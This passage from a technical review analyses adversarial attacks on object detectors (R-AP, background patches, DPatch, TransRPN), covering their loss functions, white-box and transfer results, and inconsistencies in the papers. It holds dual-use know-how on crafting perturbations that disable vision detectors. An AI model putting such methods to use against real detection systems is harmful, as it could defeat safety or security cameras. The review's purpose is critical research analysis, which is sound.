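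Rounding could remove almost all of the label loss. Networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers around 200,000 are about 0.016 apart. If the two output layers have weights of similar size, a label gradient of 0.01 can be lost when the software adds it to the shape gradient.

So although R-AP has a loss for scores and a loss for offsets, in practice it is probably an attack on the offsets. The scores may still fall, because the perturbation changes features that determine both outputs, but the score loss would contribute little to that fall. This conclusion assumes that the software adds the losses without weights, as the paper's formula does. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, also write R-AP as an unweighted sum.

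### Where the boxes go

Expanding the square gives $(t - \tau)^2 = \tau^2 - 2\tau t + t^2$. The first term is constant and the last is negligible, so minimising the shape loss amounts to maximising the plain sum of all four offsets over the positive proposals. This pushes every box in the same way, moving it right and down and making it wider and taller.

The example box from the first section is about 346 × 210 pixels, centred at (425.6, 287.2), and comes from a 256-pixel anchor. If the attack adds 1 to each offset, the centre moves to (681.6, 543.2) and the size grows to 939 × 570. After the detector clips the box at the border of the 1000 × 600 photograph, its IoU with the original box is 0.16, so a perfect proposal has become useless.

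The fixed direction is also somewhat inefficient, because if a proposal lies too far to the left of an object, the attack moves it onto the object before moving it past. In 2019, Li and colleagues replaced the constant target with the true offsets, which they expected to be more effective.

*TransRPN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021) later tested the two kinds of loss separately, using a score loss and the revised shape loss against a VGG16 Faster R-CNN. Each cut the detector's mAP at the 0.5 threshold from 47% to 2%. Either kind of loss alone can therefore disable a detector whose weights the attacker has. The test doesn't show what each loss contributed in R-AP, because the shape loss, optimiser and distortion limit all differed from those in R-AP.

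### A score threshold in a system that ranks

R-AP attacks only proposals that score above 0.4, but the RPN selects proposals by rank. Once the score of a dog's best proposal falls from 0.95 to 0.39, R-AP stops attacking its score and box offsets, even if the box still fits the dog and ranks high enough to reach the second stage.

R-AP also has no term that raises the scores of background boxes, so it can push an object down the ranking only by lowering the scores of the object's own proposals. If a box moves so far that its IoU with every object falls below 0.1, R-AP stops lowering its score. This does not hurt the attack, since the box is now useless and may keep a place among the 300 that a better one could have taken.

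Li and colleagues report that every run ended at the 210-step limit. Taken literally, the attack never removed all the positive proposals from any image, even on the RPN used to compute it. Yet the detectors with those RPNs lost most of their mAP, so the remaining positive proposals evidently helped the second stage little. The IoU requirement was only 0.1, so many of them may have fitted too loosely to be useful, which is what an attack on offsets would produce. The perturbation may also have damaged the backbone features inside boxes that did fit.

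The distortion limit of 30 dB never ended a run either. The 210 steps of length 30 can change the image by at most 6,300 in total. On a 1000 × 600 photograph, this is a root-mean-square change of at most 4.7 per colour value, or a PSNR of about 34.7 dB if the three channels change together. If PSNR is computed on luminance, the least favourable split between the channels lowers it to about 33.4 dB. Even on a 640 × 480 image, a typical size in COCO, the lowest possible value is about 30.5 dB. The step length and the number of steps therefore determined how much the attack could change a typical image.

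### Results on Faster R-CNN

Li and colleagues ran R-AP on 3,000 random images from the COCO 2014 validation set. As surrogates, they used the RPN and backbone of five Faster R-CNN detectors, built on VGG16, MobileNet, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. They tested the perturbation from each surrogate on all five detectors, along with Gaussian noise and a combined perturbation, which is half the sum of the five. The table gives mAP at the 0.5 threshold, in per cent, with the attacked detectors in the columns.

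| Perturbation from | VGG16 | MobileNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 58.7 | 46.5 | 59.6 | 63.2 | 64.6 |
| VGG16 | 5.1 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 55.5 |
| MobileNet | 56.8 | 11.0 | 56.7 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.8 | 39.5 | 10.5 | 52.8 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.8 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 16.8 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 55.0 | 41.8 | 49.8 | 53.6 | 17.3 |
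| Combined | 37.5 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 37.9 | 41.4 |

R-AP is a strong white-box attack against the detector that supplied the surrogate. It lowers mAP by 36 to 54 points. Gaussian noise changes no score by more than 0.6, so the damage comes from the perturbation's specific pattern.

The same perturbations have much less effect on the other four detectors. Across the 20 pairs in which the surrogate and the target differ, mAP falls by 7.3 points on average, compared with 46.7 points when they match. The largest drop is 12.3 points, for the VGG16 perturbation on the MobileNet detector. MobileNet perturbations lower mAP by only 2.4 to 2.9 points. All five detectors use the same RPN design, so a shared design gives an attacker only a modest effect on a detector with different weights.

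The surrogate's architecture has some effect on transfer. ResNet perturbations cause an average drop of 9.6 points on other ResNet detectors but only 5.5 points on the VGG16 and MobileNet detectors, which fits the idea that perturbations transfer better between similar backbones. VGG16 is an exception, since its perturbation transfers to the ResNet detectors about as well as the ResNet perturbations do.

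### Results on detectors that supplied no surrogate

None of the surrogates came from R-FCN, so it is the only detector in the experiments that is a black-box target for every perturbation, including the combined one. Li and colleagues also attacked two instance segmentation models, Mask R-CNN and the earlier FCIS, which outline each object as well as labelling it. Both start from an RPN's proposals. Each cell gives mAP, in per cent, at the 0.5 and 0.7 thresholds.

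| Perturbation from | R-FCN | FCIS | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 / 50.0 | 61.0 / 45.8 | 60.3 / 45.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 59.9 / 49.6 | 60.4 / 45.6 | 59.4 / 45.0 |
| VGG16 | 54.5 / 43.8 | 54.7 / 40.0 | 51.3 / 38.1 |
| MobileNet | 57.5 / 46.6 | 57.6 / 42.4 | 55.5 / 41.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.7 / 42.6 | 52.8 / 38.2 | 52.0 / 38.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 52.0 / 40.4 | 50.8 / 36.1 | 51.0 / 37.8 |
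| ResNet-152 | 54.4 / 42.9 | 53.4 / 39.1 | 51.9 / 38.8 |
| Combined | 47.0 / 35.9 | 45.9 / 32.6 | 43.6 / 31.8 |

The best single perturbation, from ResNet-101, lowers mAP at the 0.5 threshold by 8.1 points for R-FCN, 10.2 for FCIS and 9.3 for Mask R-CNN. The combined perturbation lowers it by 13.1, 15.1 and 16.7 points, respectively. These drops are far larger than those caused by noise, but each model keeps more than 70% of its clean mAP.

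Under the combined perturbation, R-FCN loses 22% of its clean mAP at a threshold of 0.5 and 28% at the stricter threshold of 0.7. The two segmentation models also lose more at 0.7, but the gaps are smaller. This suggests that some of the objects R-FCN still finds have less accurate boxes than before. An attack on box offsets would cause this, but so could damaged features in the second stage, which makes its own correction to every box. In the paper's pictures, a ResNet-50 detector misses a person altogether, while a MobileNet detector gives its target the right label but a badly shaped box.

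*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists R-AP as a black-box attack, which is how the R-AP paper presents it. The survey's classification takes an attack's transfer results into account, but the label could easily mislead readers into thinking that R-AP disables detectors whose weights the attacker lacks. An attacker without R-FCN's weights lowers that detector's mAP by about 13 points at best, whereas the white-box attack on the VGG16 detector lowers mAP by 54 points.

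### Why the combined perturbation needs care

The combined perturbation lowers the five Faster R-CNN detectors by 21 to 28 points, but this isn't a black-box result, because the sum includes a half-strength perturbation computed with each detector's own weights. The VGG16 detector falls from 59.2% to 37.5%, and the table doesn't separate the effect of the VGG16 part from that of the other four.

A fair test would combine the perturbations from four of the surrogates and apply the result to the fifth, but Li and colleagues' tables do not include this test. The best available estimate of the combination's effect on an unfamiliar model comes from R-FCN and the two segmentation models. Their scores drop by 13 to 17 points, much less than those of the Faster R-CNN detectors.

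The combined perturbation also changes the image by a different amount than each of its parts does. If the five perturbations had equal length and unrelated directions, half their sum would be $\sqrt{5}/2 \approx 1.12$ times as long as each one, and the PSNR would be about 1 dB lower. If they all pointed the same way, it would be 2.5 times as long, and the PSNR would be about 8 dB lower. As with DAG's summed perturbations, some of the gain could therefore come from the extra distortion.

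Li and colleagues also plotted mAP against PSNR to compare perturbations at the same level of distortion. The combined perturbation still lowers mAP the most on R-FCN, FCIS and Mask R-CNN, so combining surrogates seems to help transfer apart from any effect of distortion. Gaussian noise has only a small effect even as the PSNR falls, so distortion alone doesn't explain the result.

On the five Faster R-CNN detectors, the curves show each detector's own perturbation doing better than the combined one, as expected when the attacker has the weights. Matching the PSNR makes the distortions comparable, but the combined perturbation is still not a black-box attack on these models. It also takes more computation, because it needs five runs of 210 steps each.

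### An independent test of R-AP

Chow and colleagues ran R-AP on the whole PASCAL VOC test set, using a VGG16 Faster R-CNN as both surrogate and target. The attack lowered the detector's mAP from 67.4% to 4.8%, so a different group replicated the white-box result on another dataset.

R-AP changed about half the pixels, and the largest change was about 21 on the scale from 0 to 255. Structural similarity (SSIM) to the original images was 0.994, where 1 means identical. The average distortion is very small, but R-AP does not limit how much any one pixel can change.

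The perturbations hardly affected single-stage detectors. SSD300, a version of SSD that takes 300 × 300 images, fell from 76.1% to 75.8%, and SSD512 from 79.8% to 76.8%, although both use the same VGG16 backbone architecture as the surrogate. Two versions of YOLOv3 lost 1.6 and 2.4 points.

Chow and colleagues found a more surprising weakness when they resized the attacked images. They computed the perturbations at 600 × 600 pixels, then tested the images at other sizes on the same detector with the same weights. The values are mAP in per cent.

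| Input size in pixels | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 65.3 | 67.9 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| R-AP at 600 × 600, then resized | 58.5 | 54.3 | 57.0 | 4.8 | 53.2 | 50.1 |

R-AP lowers the detector's accuracy by 63 points at the original image size, but by 15 at 700 × 700 and only 7 at 300 × 300. Chow and colleagues used nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies pixel values instead of blending them, because they had found it preserves the adversarial pattern better. Smoother resizing might weaken R-AP even more.

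This makes the transfer results on COCO harder to interpret. If a target rescales its input differently from the surrogate, a perturbation can lose most of its strength before it reaches the target's network. The five Faster R-CNN detectors come from one implementation and probably rescale images the same way, so resizing is unlikely to explain the weak transfer among them. It could explain part of the weak transfer to R-FCN and the segmentation models if their preprocessing differed.

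R-AP is also slow. Chow and colleagues measured 4.0 seconds per image for the attack and detection together, compared with 0.14 seconds for detection alone, and reported more than 30 iterations. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which R-AP used 50 to 100 model queries and took at least a minute per image. Li and colleagues' own runs all went to 210 steps. Differences in hardware could explain the times but not the iteration counts, so the three groups probably used different settings or stopping rules. Even at 4.0 seconds per image, R-AP is too slow to attack live video frame by frame.

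### Does attacking the RPN buy anything?

Chow and colleagues also ran DAG on the same detector. It lowered mAP slightly further than R-AP did, to 3.6%, and with less distortion, but took twice as long. Both attacks transferred poorly to the four single-stage detectors, with average drops of 1.5 points for DAG and 1.8 for R-AP.

For two-stage targets, the closest comparison is between separate experiments. A DAG perturbation from a VGG16 Faster R-CNN lowered two R-FCN detectors on PASCAL VOC by 5.3 and 5.8 points, and an R-AP perturbation from a VGG16 surrogate lowered R-FCN on COCO by 5.6 points. The comparison is rough because the datasets, clean scores and distortions differ, but it gives no sign that a loss on the RPN's outputs transfers better than a loss on the second stage's labels. Li and colleagues suggest combining the two attacks, since they act on different stages of the detector.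 *TransRPN* attributes the weak transfer of output losses to overfitting to the surrogate's RPN.

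## Attacks that push false proposals to the top

The RPN passes on only its highest-ranked proposals, so an attacker can remove an object's proposals by raising enough background proposals above them. R-AP has no loss term for this, but *Attacking Object Detectors via Imperceptible Patches on Background* (Li, Bian and Lyu, 2019) adds one in an attack on the RPNs of five Faster R-CNN detectors. The attack changes only a few rectangles of background, so it has to disrupt the detection of objects without changing their pixels. An extended paper by Li and colleagues applies the same method to single-stage detectors. Both versions are white-box attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image.

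### Why background pixels can change an object's proposals

The receptive field of an output is the region of the image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a chain of layers with kernel widths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

For VGG16, the layers before the RPN have a receptive field 196 pixels wide. The RPN's 3 × 3 window adds 2 × 16 = 32 pixels, because neighbouring positions on the feature map are 16 pixels apart in the image. The total is 228 pixels, as Ren and colleagues state. If an object 128 pixels wide sits at the centre of this field, the RPN's output for it also depends on 50 pixels of background on each side.

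The ResNets have much larger receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues list 483 pixels for the whole of ResNet-50, 1,027 for ResNet-101 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. An RPN usually reads the fourth of the five stages, where the same formula gives 323, 867 and 1,347 pixels, the last of which is wider than a 1000 × 600 photograph.

An attack's reach is smaller than these widths. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures a pixel's influence as the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. An attacker's gradient is built from the same derivatives. Central pixels have more influence because more paths connect them to the output. In one dimension, for example, two layers with kernels of width 3 connect five pixels to an output by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths.

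With 20 such layers and equal weights, the receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but about 95% of the influence comes from the central 15. The full field grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the central part that carries most of the influence grows only with the square root of that number. Trained detectors differ from this simple case, but the preprint's results follow the same general pattern, with the attack weakening as the patches moved away from the objects.

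A test on a single-stage detector gives more direct evidence that receptive fields make such attacks possible. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) placed a visible patch in the corner of each image, away from all objects of the class under attack. The patch covered less than 6% of the image and cut YOLOv2's mAP from 76.9% to 56.2%. They then trained a YOLOv2 whose later layers had 1 × 1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field. A patch had no effect on this detector's mAP, which stayed at 59.6%, but that was 17 points below the original detector's mAP on images without a patch.

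### The three losses

The attack minimises the sum of a true-positive class loss, a true-positive shape loss and a false-positive class loss. Let $z_j = 1$ for proposals that have an IoU above 0.5 with an object and a score above 0.1. Let $r_j = 1$ for proposals that overlap no object and have an IoU above 0.1 with a patch. Both indicators are otherwise 0. An RPN distinguishes only object from background, so for an RPN the losses in the extended paper reduce to

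$$L_{\text{class}} = -\sum_j z_j \log(1 - s_j), \qquad L_{\text{false}} = -\sum_j r_j \log s_j,$$

$$L_{\text{shape}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j z_j \sum_{k \in \{x,y,w,h\}} (t_{k,j} - \bar t_{k,j})^2\Big),$$

where $\bar t_{k,j}$ is the true offset from the anchor to the object's box. Minimising the class loss lowers the scores of good proposals, and minimising the false-positive loss raises the scores of background proposals around the patches.

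The preprint instead uses $\sum z_j \log s_j$ for the class loss and $\sum r_j \log(1 - s_j)$ for the false-positive loss. These push the scores in the same directions as the extended paper's losses. But the class loss has the same form as R-AP's label loss, so it is also weakest on the highest-scoring proposals, and the false-positive loss is weakest on the lowest-scoring ones. For a background proposal with a score of 0.01, the gradient of the false-positive loss with respect to the logit has a size of 0.01 in the preprint and 0.99 in the extended paper.

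Unlike R-AP's shape loss, the new one has no fixed target offset. It pushes each offset further from its true value in whichever direction it already errs, so a box slightly too far left moves further left. Writing $D$ for the sum of all the squared errors, the gradient for one offset of a positive proposal is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{shape}}}{\partial t_{k,j}} = -2(t_{k,j} - \bar t_{k,j})\,e^{-D}.$$

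The gradient of the shape loss never exceeds 0.86 in size, compared with about 200,000 in R-AP, so this loss can't outweigh the others. But its gradient can nearly vanish. If 100 positive proposals each had a total squared error of 0.1, $D$ would be 10 and the factor $e^{-D}$ about 0.00005. Rescaling the gradient restores the step length when the attack uses only the shape loss, but when the class losses are added, the shape loss might contribute almost nothing.

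The preprint's results fit this explanation. Averaged over the five detectors, mAP at the 0.7 threshold was 32.8% with the class loss, 30.3% with the shape loss and 32.1% with both. Li and colleagues attribute the small benefit of combining the losses to the distortion limit, which may stop the attack before it can exploit both. That would also account for the results.

### Placing and growing the patches

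The attack first groups objects that lie close together and gives each group three patches. Each patch starts at about a fifth of the object's size, in one of five aspect ratios. The method slides candidate rectangles over the background and chooses those with the largest total gradient, so the patches begin where a small change would affect the loss most. In the extended paper, the patches must not overlap, and their starting distance from the objects must be at least 0.2 times the longest side of the largest object's box.

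At each later step, a patch grows on one side by 2% of the image's shorter side, in the direction that adds the most gradient. The attack then changes only the pixels inside the patches, with a total step length of 30, as in R-AP. It stops when it reaches 250 steps, when no positive proposals remain, or when the PSNR inside the patches falls below a limit.

On a 1000 × 600 photograph each expansion is 12 pixels, so 250 expansions would add up to 3,000 pixels. The preprint sets a maximum patch size to prevent this but doesn't give its value, so it is hard to tell how big the patches it calls "small" are.

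For two-stage detectors, the extended paper sets the PSNR limit at 35 dB, which allows a root-mean-square change of 4.5 out of 255 inside the patches. If the patches cover 10% of the photograph, about 64 steps in the same direction would reach that limit. The limit can therefore stop this attack early, but it never stopped a run of R-AP.

Li and colleagues also tried a simpler method in the preprint. They computed a perturbation for the whole image from the class and shape losses, then deleted it on and near the objects. The remaining background perturbation lowered mAP by only 1.6 to 4.4 points. Most of the damage from an ordinary perturbation evidently comes from pixels on or near the objects, so a background attack needs its own optimisation.

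### Results on the detectors under attack

Li and colleagues attacked five Faster R-CNN detectors and eight single-stage detectors, using 2,000 random images from the COCO 2014 validation set. The single-stage detectors were SSD and two of its variants, RFB and FSSD, each with VGG16 and ResNet-50, plus YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 with MobileNet. The table gives the Faster R-CNN results as mAP in per cent, at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7.

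| Backbone and threshold | Clean | Class loss | Shape loss | False-positive loss | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 0.5 | 62.4 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 41.9 |
| VGG16, 0.7 | 48.7 | 38.8 | 38.0 | 38.3 | 32.7 |
| MobileNet, 0.5 | 46.1 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 36.0 | 26.6 |
| MobileNet, 0.7 | 32.9 | 22.5 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 19.3 |
| ResNet-50, 0.5 | 64.7 | 47.7 | 47.2 | 52.2 | 39.8 |
| ResNet-50, 0.7 | 52.7 | 40.1 | 35.1 | 43.9 | 33.4 |
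| ResNet-101, 0.5 | 66.0 | 39.9 | 42.0 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| ResNet-101, 0.7 | 56.0 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 48.5 | 31.2 |
| ResNet-152, 0.5 | 70.0 | 38.3 | 42.3 | 56.0 | 36.8 |
| ResNet-152, 0.7 | 60.0 | 30.1 | 27.2 | 48.3 | 31.7 |

When the attack uses all three losses, the VGG16 detector's score drops by 20.5 points at the 0.5 threshold and the ResNet-152 detector's by 33.2. Random noise with the same distortion changes no Faster R-CNN score by more than 1.1 points, so the drop is a real effect of the patches outside the objects. The attack does much less damage than R-AP, which changes the whole image.

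The losses that act on the objects' own proposals do more damage when the backbone has a larger receptive field. In the table's order, from smallest receptive field to largest, the class loss lowers mAP at 0.5 by 11.7, 14.5, 17.0, 26.1 and 31.7 points. The false-positive loss lowers it by 10.1 to 14.0 points on every backbone. This pattern is expected under the receptive-field explanation, because a patch has to reach a distant object to lower that object's score but can raise the score of a box around itself in any network. The backbones also differ in depth and clean accuracy, so results from five detectors aren't enough to confirm the explanation.

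Results by object size support the same conclusion. In the preprint, Li and colleagues divided the objects into four groups by size. Among the smallest objects, the attack removed 77% to 93% of each detector's mAP. Among the largest, the VGG16 detector's mAP fell only from 64.1% to 60.7%, while the ResNet-152 detector's fell from 72.0% to 43.2%. When a VGG16 window lies at the centre of an object 500 pixels wide, its whole 228-pixel receptive field is inside the object, so no background patch can affect its output, whereas the ResNet-152 receptive field extends well beyond the object. The VGG16 RPN can still propose a box around the whole object, because Ren and colleagues designed the RPN to predict boxes larger than its receptive field.

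The preprint also reports that images with closely spaced objects need fewer patches per object, and attributes this to overlapping receptive fields. But the method assigns three patches to each group of nearby objects, so close spacing would reduce the number of patches per object even if the fields didn't overlap.

The preprint and the extended paper report identical two-stage detector scores for every loss that appears in both, yet they describe different class losses, overlap thresholds and PSNR limits (42 dB and 35 dB). It's implausible that two different attacks would produce identical scores, so at least one description probably doesn't match the experiments. How much damage the attacks do at a given level of distortion is therefore uncertain.

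### What the false proposals do

A false proposal can hurt a two-stage detector by displacing a true proposal from the 300 passed to the second stage. It can also survive the second stage and become a false detection. Li and colleagues expect such false detections to be common because the second stage uses the same features that made the RPN respond to the patch.

The drop in mAP doesn't separate these effects. Suppose a detector finds all ten dogs in a test set with no false detections, and an attack then adds ten false "dog" boxes with higher confidence than any of the correct boxes. The detector still finds every dog, but average precision falls from 100% to 50% or less. Saha and colleagues guarded against this by removing false detections at the patch before computing mAP. Without such a correction or a count of surviving true proposals, the 12-point average drop from the false-positive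 loss is not evidence that true proposals were displaced.

Displacing real objects from the proposal list is probably difficult, because about 200 false proposals would usually have to outrank an object's best box. The attack raises the scores only of boxes that overlap a patch, and NMS removes many of these. Most of the drop more likely comes from false detections, together with any damage the patches do to nearby features.

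An attack on the RPN can't control the class of the false detections, because objectness scores aren't specific to a class. Against single-stage detectors, Li and colleagues could choose to create false "person" boxes. Their attack lowered average mAP over the eight detectors only from 49.1% to 45.1%, but mAP is a poor measure of success here. COCO has 80 classes, so reducing the average precision for people to zero would lower mAP by at most 1.25 points, and the rest of the drop must come from other classes.

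### Does the second stage blunt the shape attack?

Li and colleagues state that the shape loss is less effective on two-stage detectors than on single-stage ones, because the second stage corrects the boxes again. This can be checked against their average scores for the five two-stage and eight single-stage detectors. The table shows the percentage of clean mAP that each attack removes, calculated from those averages.

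| Loss | Two-stage, 0.5 | Single-stage, 0.5 | Two-stage, 0.7 | Single-stage, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 32.7 | 23.7 | 34.5 | 28.6 |
| Shape | 29.7 | 29.9 | 39.6 | 39.5 |
| False-positive | 19.5 | 37.6 | 17.9 | 31.4 |
| All three | 41.4 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 47.4 |

The shape loss reduces the accuracy of both kinds of detector by almost exactly the same proportion at both thresholds, though two-stage detectors lose more percentage points. The comparison favours the claim because Li and colleagues allowed more distortion on single-stage detectors (a limit of 30 dB, compared with 35 dB for two-stage detectors). With equal limits, the single-stage detectors would probably have lost less.

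A weaker version of the claim is defensible. At the 0.5 threshold, the shape loss does slightly less damage than the class loss on two-stage detectors but more on single-stage ones. At 0.7, however, it does more damage on all five two-stage detectors. If the second stage had corrected most of the boxes well, the 0.7 scores would have fallen less.

The second stage probably corrects some boxes, as Hosang and colleagues' measurements on clean images suggest. It may correct fewer under attack because the patches also change the features it relies on. Comparing each box's fit before and after the second stage would test this directly, unlike final mAP.

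The false-positive loss shows the larger difference in the table, removing about twice as much from single-stage detectors at 0.5. A background box with a high class score is already a detection in a single-stage detector, whereas the second stage of a two-stage detector can still reject it. The looser distortion limit may also account for part of the gap.

### Transfer to other detectors

Li and colleagues tested the patches from each of eight detectors on all eight. The table gives mAP at the 0.5 threshold, in per cent, with the attacked detectors in the columns. "FR" stands for Faster R-CNN.

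| Patches from | FR VGG16 | FR ResNet-50 | FR ResNet-101 | FR ResNet-152 | SSD VGG16 | SSD ResNet-50 | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 64.7 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 48.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| FR VGG16 | 41.9 | 61.6 | 63.0 | 67.8 | 46.7 | 46.2 | 44.5 | 48.7 |
| FR ResNet-50 | 60.3 | 39.8 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 46.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| FR ResNet-101 | 62.2 | 60.7 | 36.2 | 66.3 | 47.7 | 46.5 | 47.1 | 48.3 |
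| FR ResNet-152 | 61.9 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 36.8 | 47.6 | 46.8 | 44.8 | 48.8 |
| SSD VGG16 | 60.3 | 64.2 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 24.5 | 45.4 | 46.5 | 48.3 |
| SSD ResNet-50 | 61.4 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.4 | 47.5 | 27.9 | 46.5 | 49.1 |
| YOLOv2 | 61.6 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 46.6 | 22.3 | 45.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 61.7 | 64.5 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 47.8 | 46.5 | 39.9 | 33.3 |

Patches lower the mAP of the four Faster R-CNN detectors by an average of 27.1 points when computed on the detector under attack, but by only 3.0 points when computed on one of the other three. For example, patches computed on the ResNet-50 detector lower the VGG16 detector's mAP by 2.1 points, to 60.3%. The largest drop among these pairs, from ResNet-152 to ResNet-101, is doubtful because the paper gives that pair a higher score at 0.7 than at 0.5, which is probably a misprint. Patches transferred between two-stage and single-stage detectors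 lower mAP by an average of 0.6 points in either direction, no more than random noise can.

A shared RPN design is therefore not enough to make these patches transfer. Patches from the VGG16 SSD, which has no RPN, lower the VGG16 Faster R-CNN's score by 2.1 points, the same as patches from the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN. The largest undisputed transfer in the table, 6.7 points, is from YOLOv3 to YOLOv2, which both use a MobileNet backbone and have no RPN.

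Several features of the setup make transfer harder, so the results don't rule out a stronger attack that exploits the shared design. The patches change only part of the image, and only slightly. The surrogate's gradients determine both the positions and the pixels of the patches, and the attack stops once the surrogate has no positive proposals left, even if more steps would help against other detectors. The attack also uses plain iteration without momentum, a method that transferred poorly in Dong and colleagues' tests on classifiers.

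Differences in receptive field may also make transfer harder. A patch that lowers an object's score in ResNet-152 may lie outside the VGG16 detector's much smaller receptive field. This would explain why VGG16 patches reduce the three ResNet detectors' performance by 2.2 to 3.1 points, while ResNet patches reduce the VGG16 detector's by only 0.2 to 2.1. However, transfer among the ResNets doesn't follow this pattern, and most of the differences are small.

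Small distortion probably doesn't fully explain why the background patches transfer poorly between detectors. R-AP changed the entire image and caused larger drops on the same four Faster R-CNN detectors, but its average drop on another detector was still only about 17% of its white-box drop, compared with 11% for the background patches.

Visible patches can apparently transfer much better. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a single patch for use on many images, with no limit on how much its pixels could change. They used the patch's box as the only ground truth so that the detector would treat the patch as the only region of interest. A patch trained on YOLO reduced the mAP of a ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN from 75.1% to 1.7% on PASCAL VOC, and one trained on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's from 65.7% to 0.02%.

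If these figures are right, a strong enough patch can transfer between detectors that don't share an RPN. The figures need some caution, because the patch from Faster R-CNN did more damage to YOLO than a patch trained on YOLO itself, which left YOLO at 1.85%. The paper is also inconsistent about patches without a target class, which reduced Faster R-CNN to 0% according to its text but 2.9% according to its table.

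## Attacks on intermediate features

R-AP and the background patches are most effective against the detector whose gradients were used to create them. In *TransRPN*, Li and colleagues attribute this to losses based on the RPN's outputs, so their attack instead targets the feature maps from which the RPN computes its scores and offsets. A perturbation created with one Faster R-CNN ruins detection by Faster R-CNNs with other backbones and also badly degrades SSD and YOLO.

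Li and colleagues reason that an RPN probably shares feature-level properties with SSD and YOLO, since it predicts boxes and scores in a single pass much as they do. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018) had already found in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* that attacks on image classifiers transfer better when they push an altered image's intermediate features away from those of the clean image.

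### The feature loss

Write $f_i$ for the surrogate's $i$-th chosen feature map on the clean image, laid out as one long vector, and $f'_i$ for the same map on the altered image. TransRPN minimises

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{f_i^{\top} f'_i}{\|f_i\|\,\|f'_i\|}, \qquad k = 3.$$

Each term is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

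Suppose a feature map has only three values, (3, 4, 0) on the clean image and (3, 0, 4) on the altered one. Both vectors have length 5 and their dot product is 9, so their cosine similarity is 9/25 = 0.36. If the attack had instead doubled every value, to (6, 8, 0), the cosine similarity would still be 1, although the Euclidean distance from the clean values is almost the same for both changes (5.7 and 5). The cosine loss therefore depends on the pattern of features, and an attack cannot improve it by scaling them all equally.

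The gradient of one term with respect to the altered features is

$$\frac{1}{\|f'\|}\left(\frac{f}{\|f\|} - \cos\theta\,\frac{f'}{\|f'\|}\right),$$

which is about (0.077, 0.160, −0.058) in the example. The attack moves against the gradient, so it tries to lower the two features that were strong on the clean image and raise the one that was absent. The second feature is already 0, and in a map taken after the usual ReLU activation it can't go any lower. With such maps the loss ranges from 0 to 1, although Li and colleagues give the general range of −1 to 1.

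The published algorithm starts from the clean image, where the cosine is at its maximum and the gradient is exactly zero, yet it divides the gradient by its own size. In practice, rounding errors probably produce a tiny gradient, which the division scales up, so the first step would be close to random. A little random noise in the starting image would avoid this problem. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, describe adding such noise as the typical way to begin.

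TransRPN uses three feature maps from the backbone. In VGG16, these are the maps after layers Conv3-3, Conv4-3 and Conv5-3, which have a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of the image's resolution. In the ResNets, they are the maps after the first three residual blocks. "Blocks" is ambiguous, since a ResNet consists of large stages that each contain several small residual units. If Li and colleagues mean stages, the third map is the usual input to an RPN, which would match the choice of Conv5-3 in VGG16. If they mean units, all three maps come from the first stage and have a quarter of the image's resolution.

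The loss covers every position in the image, including the background, so TransRPN, unlike R-AP, does not need ground-truth boxes. It needs only the clean image and the surrogate's weights.

### The update and its settings

TransRPN minimises its loss, so it uses the momentum method of Dong and colleagues with the sign of each step reversed. Li and colleagues set the decay factor to 0.5 and the step size to 1, and they allow each pixel to change by at most 15 out of 255. The attack takes at most 20 steps.

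A decay factor of 0.5 makes the momentum weak, because earlier gradients can outweigh the current one only when the current one is smaller. In the earlier example of a pixel whose scaled gradients are +1, +1, −1 and +1, a factor of 1 kept the running sum positive. With 0.5 the sums are 1, 1.5, −0.25 and 0.875, so the pixel reverses direction at the third step, just as it would without momentum.

The pseudocode stops the whole attack as soon as any pixel would change by more than 15, instead of holding that pixel at the limit, and returns the image from the previous step. A pixel that moves the same way every time would exceed the limit on the sixteenth step. With more than a million colour values, at least one almost certainly does this, so most runs probably last about 15 steps. Li and colleagues also varied the step size from 0.2 to 2 with no cap on the number of steps, and the attack worked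 about equally well throughout.

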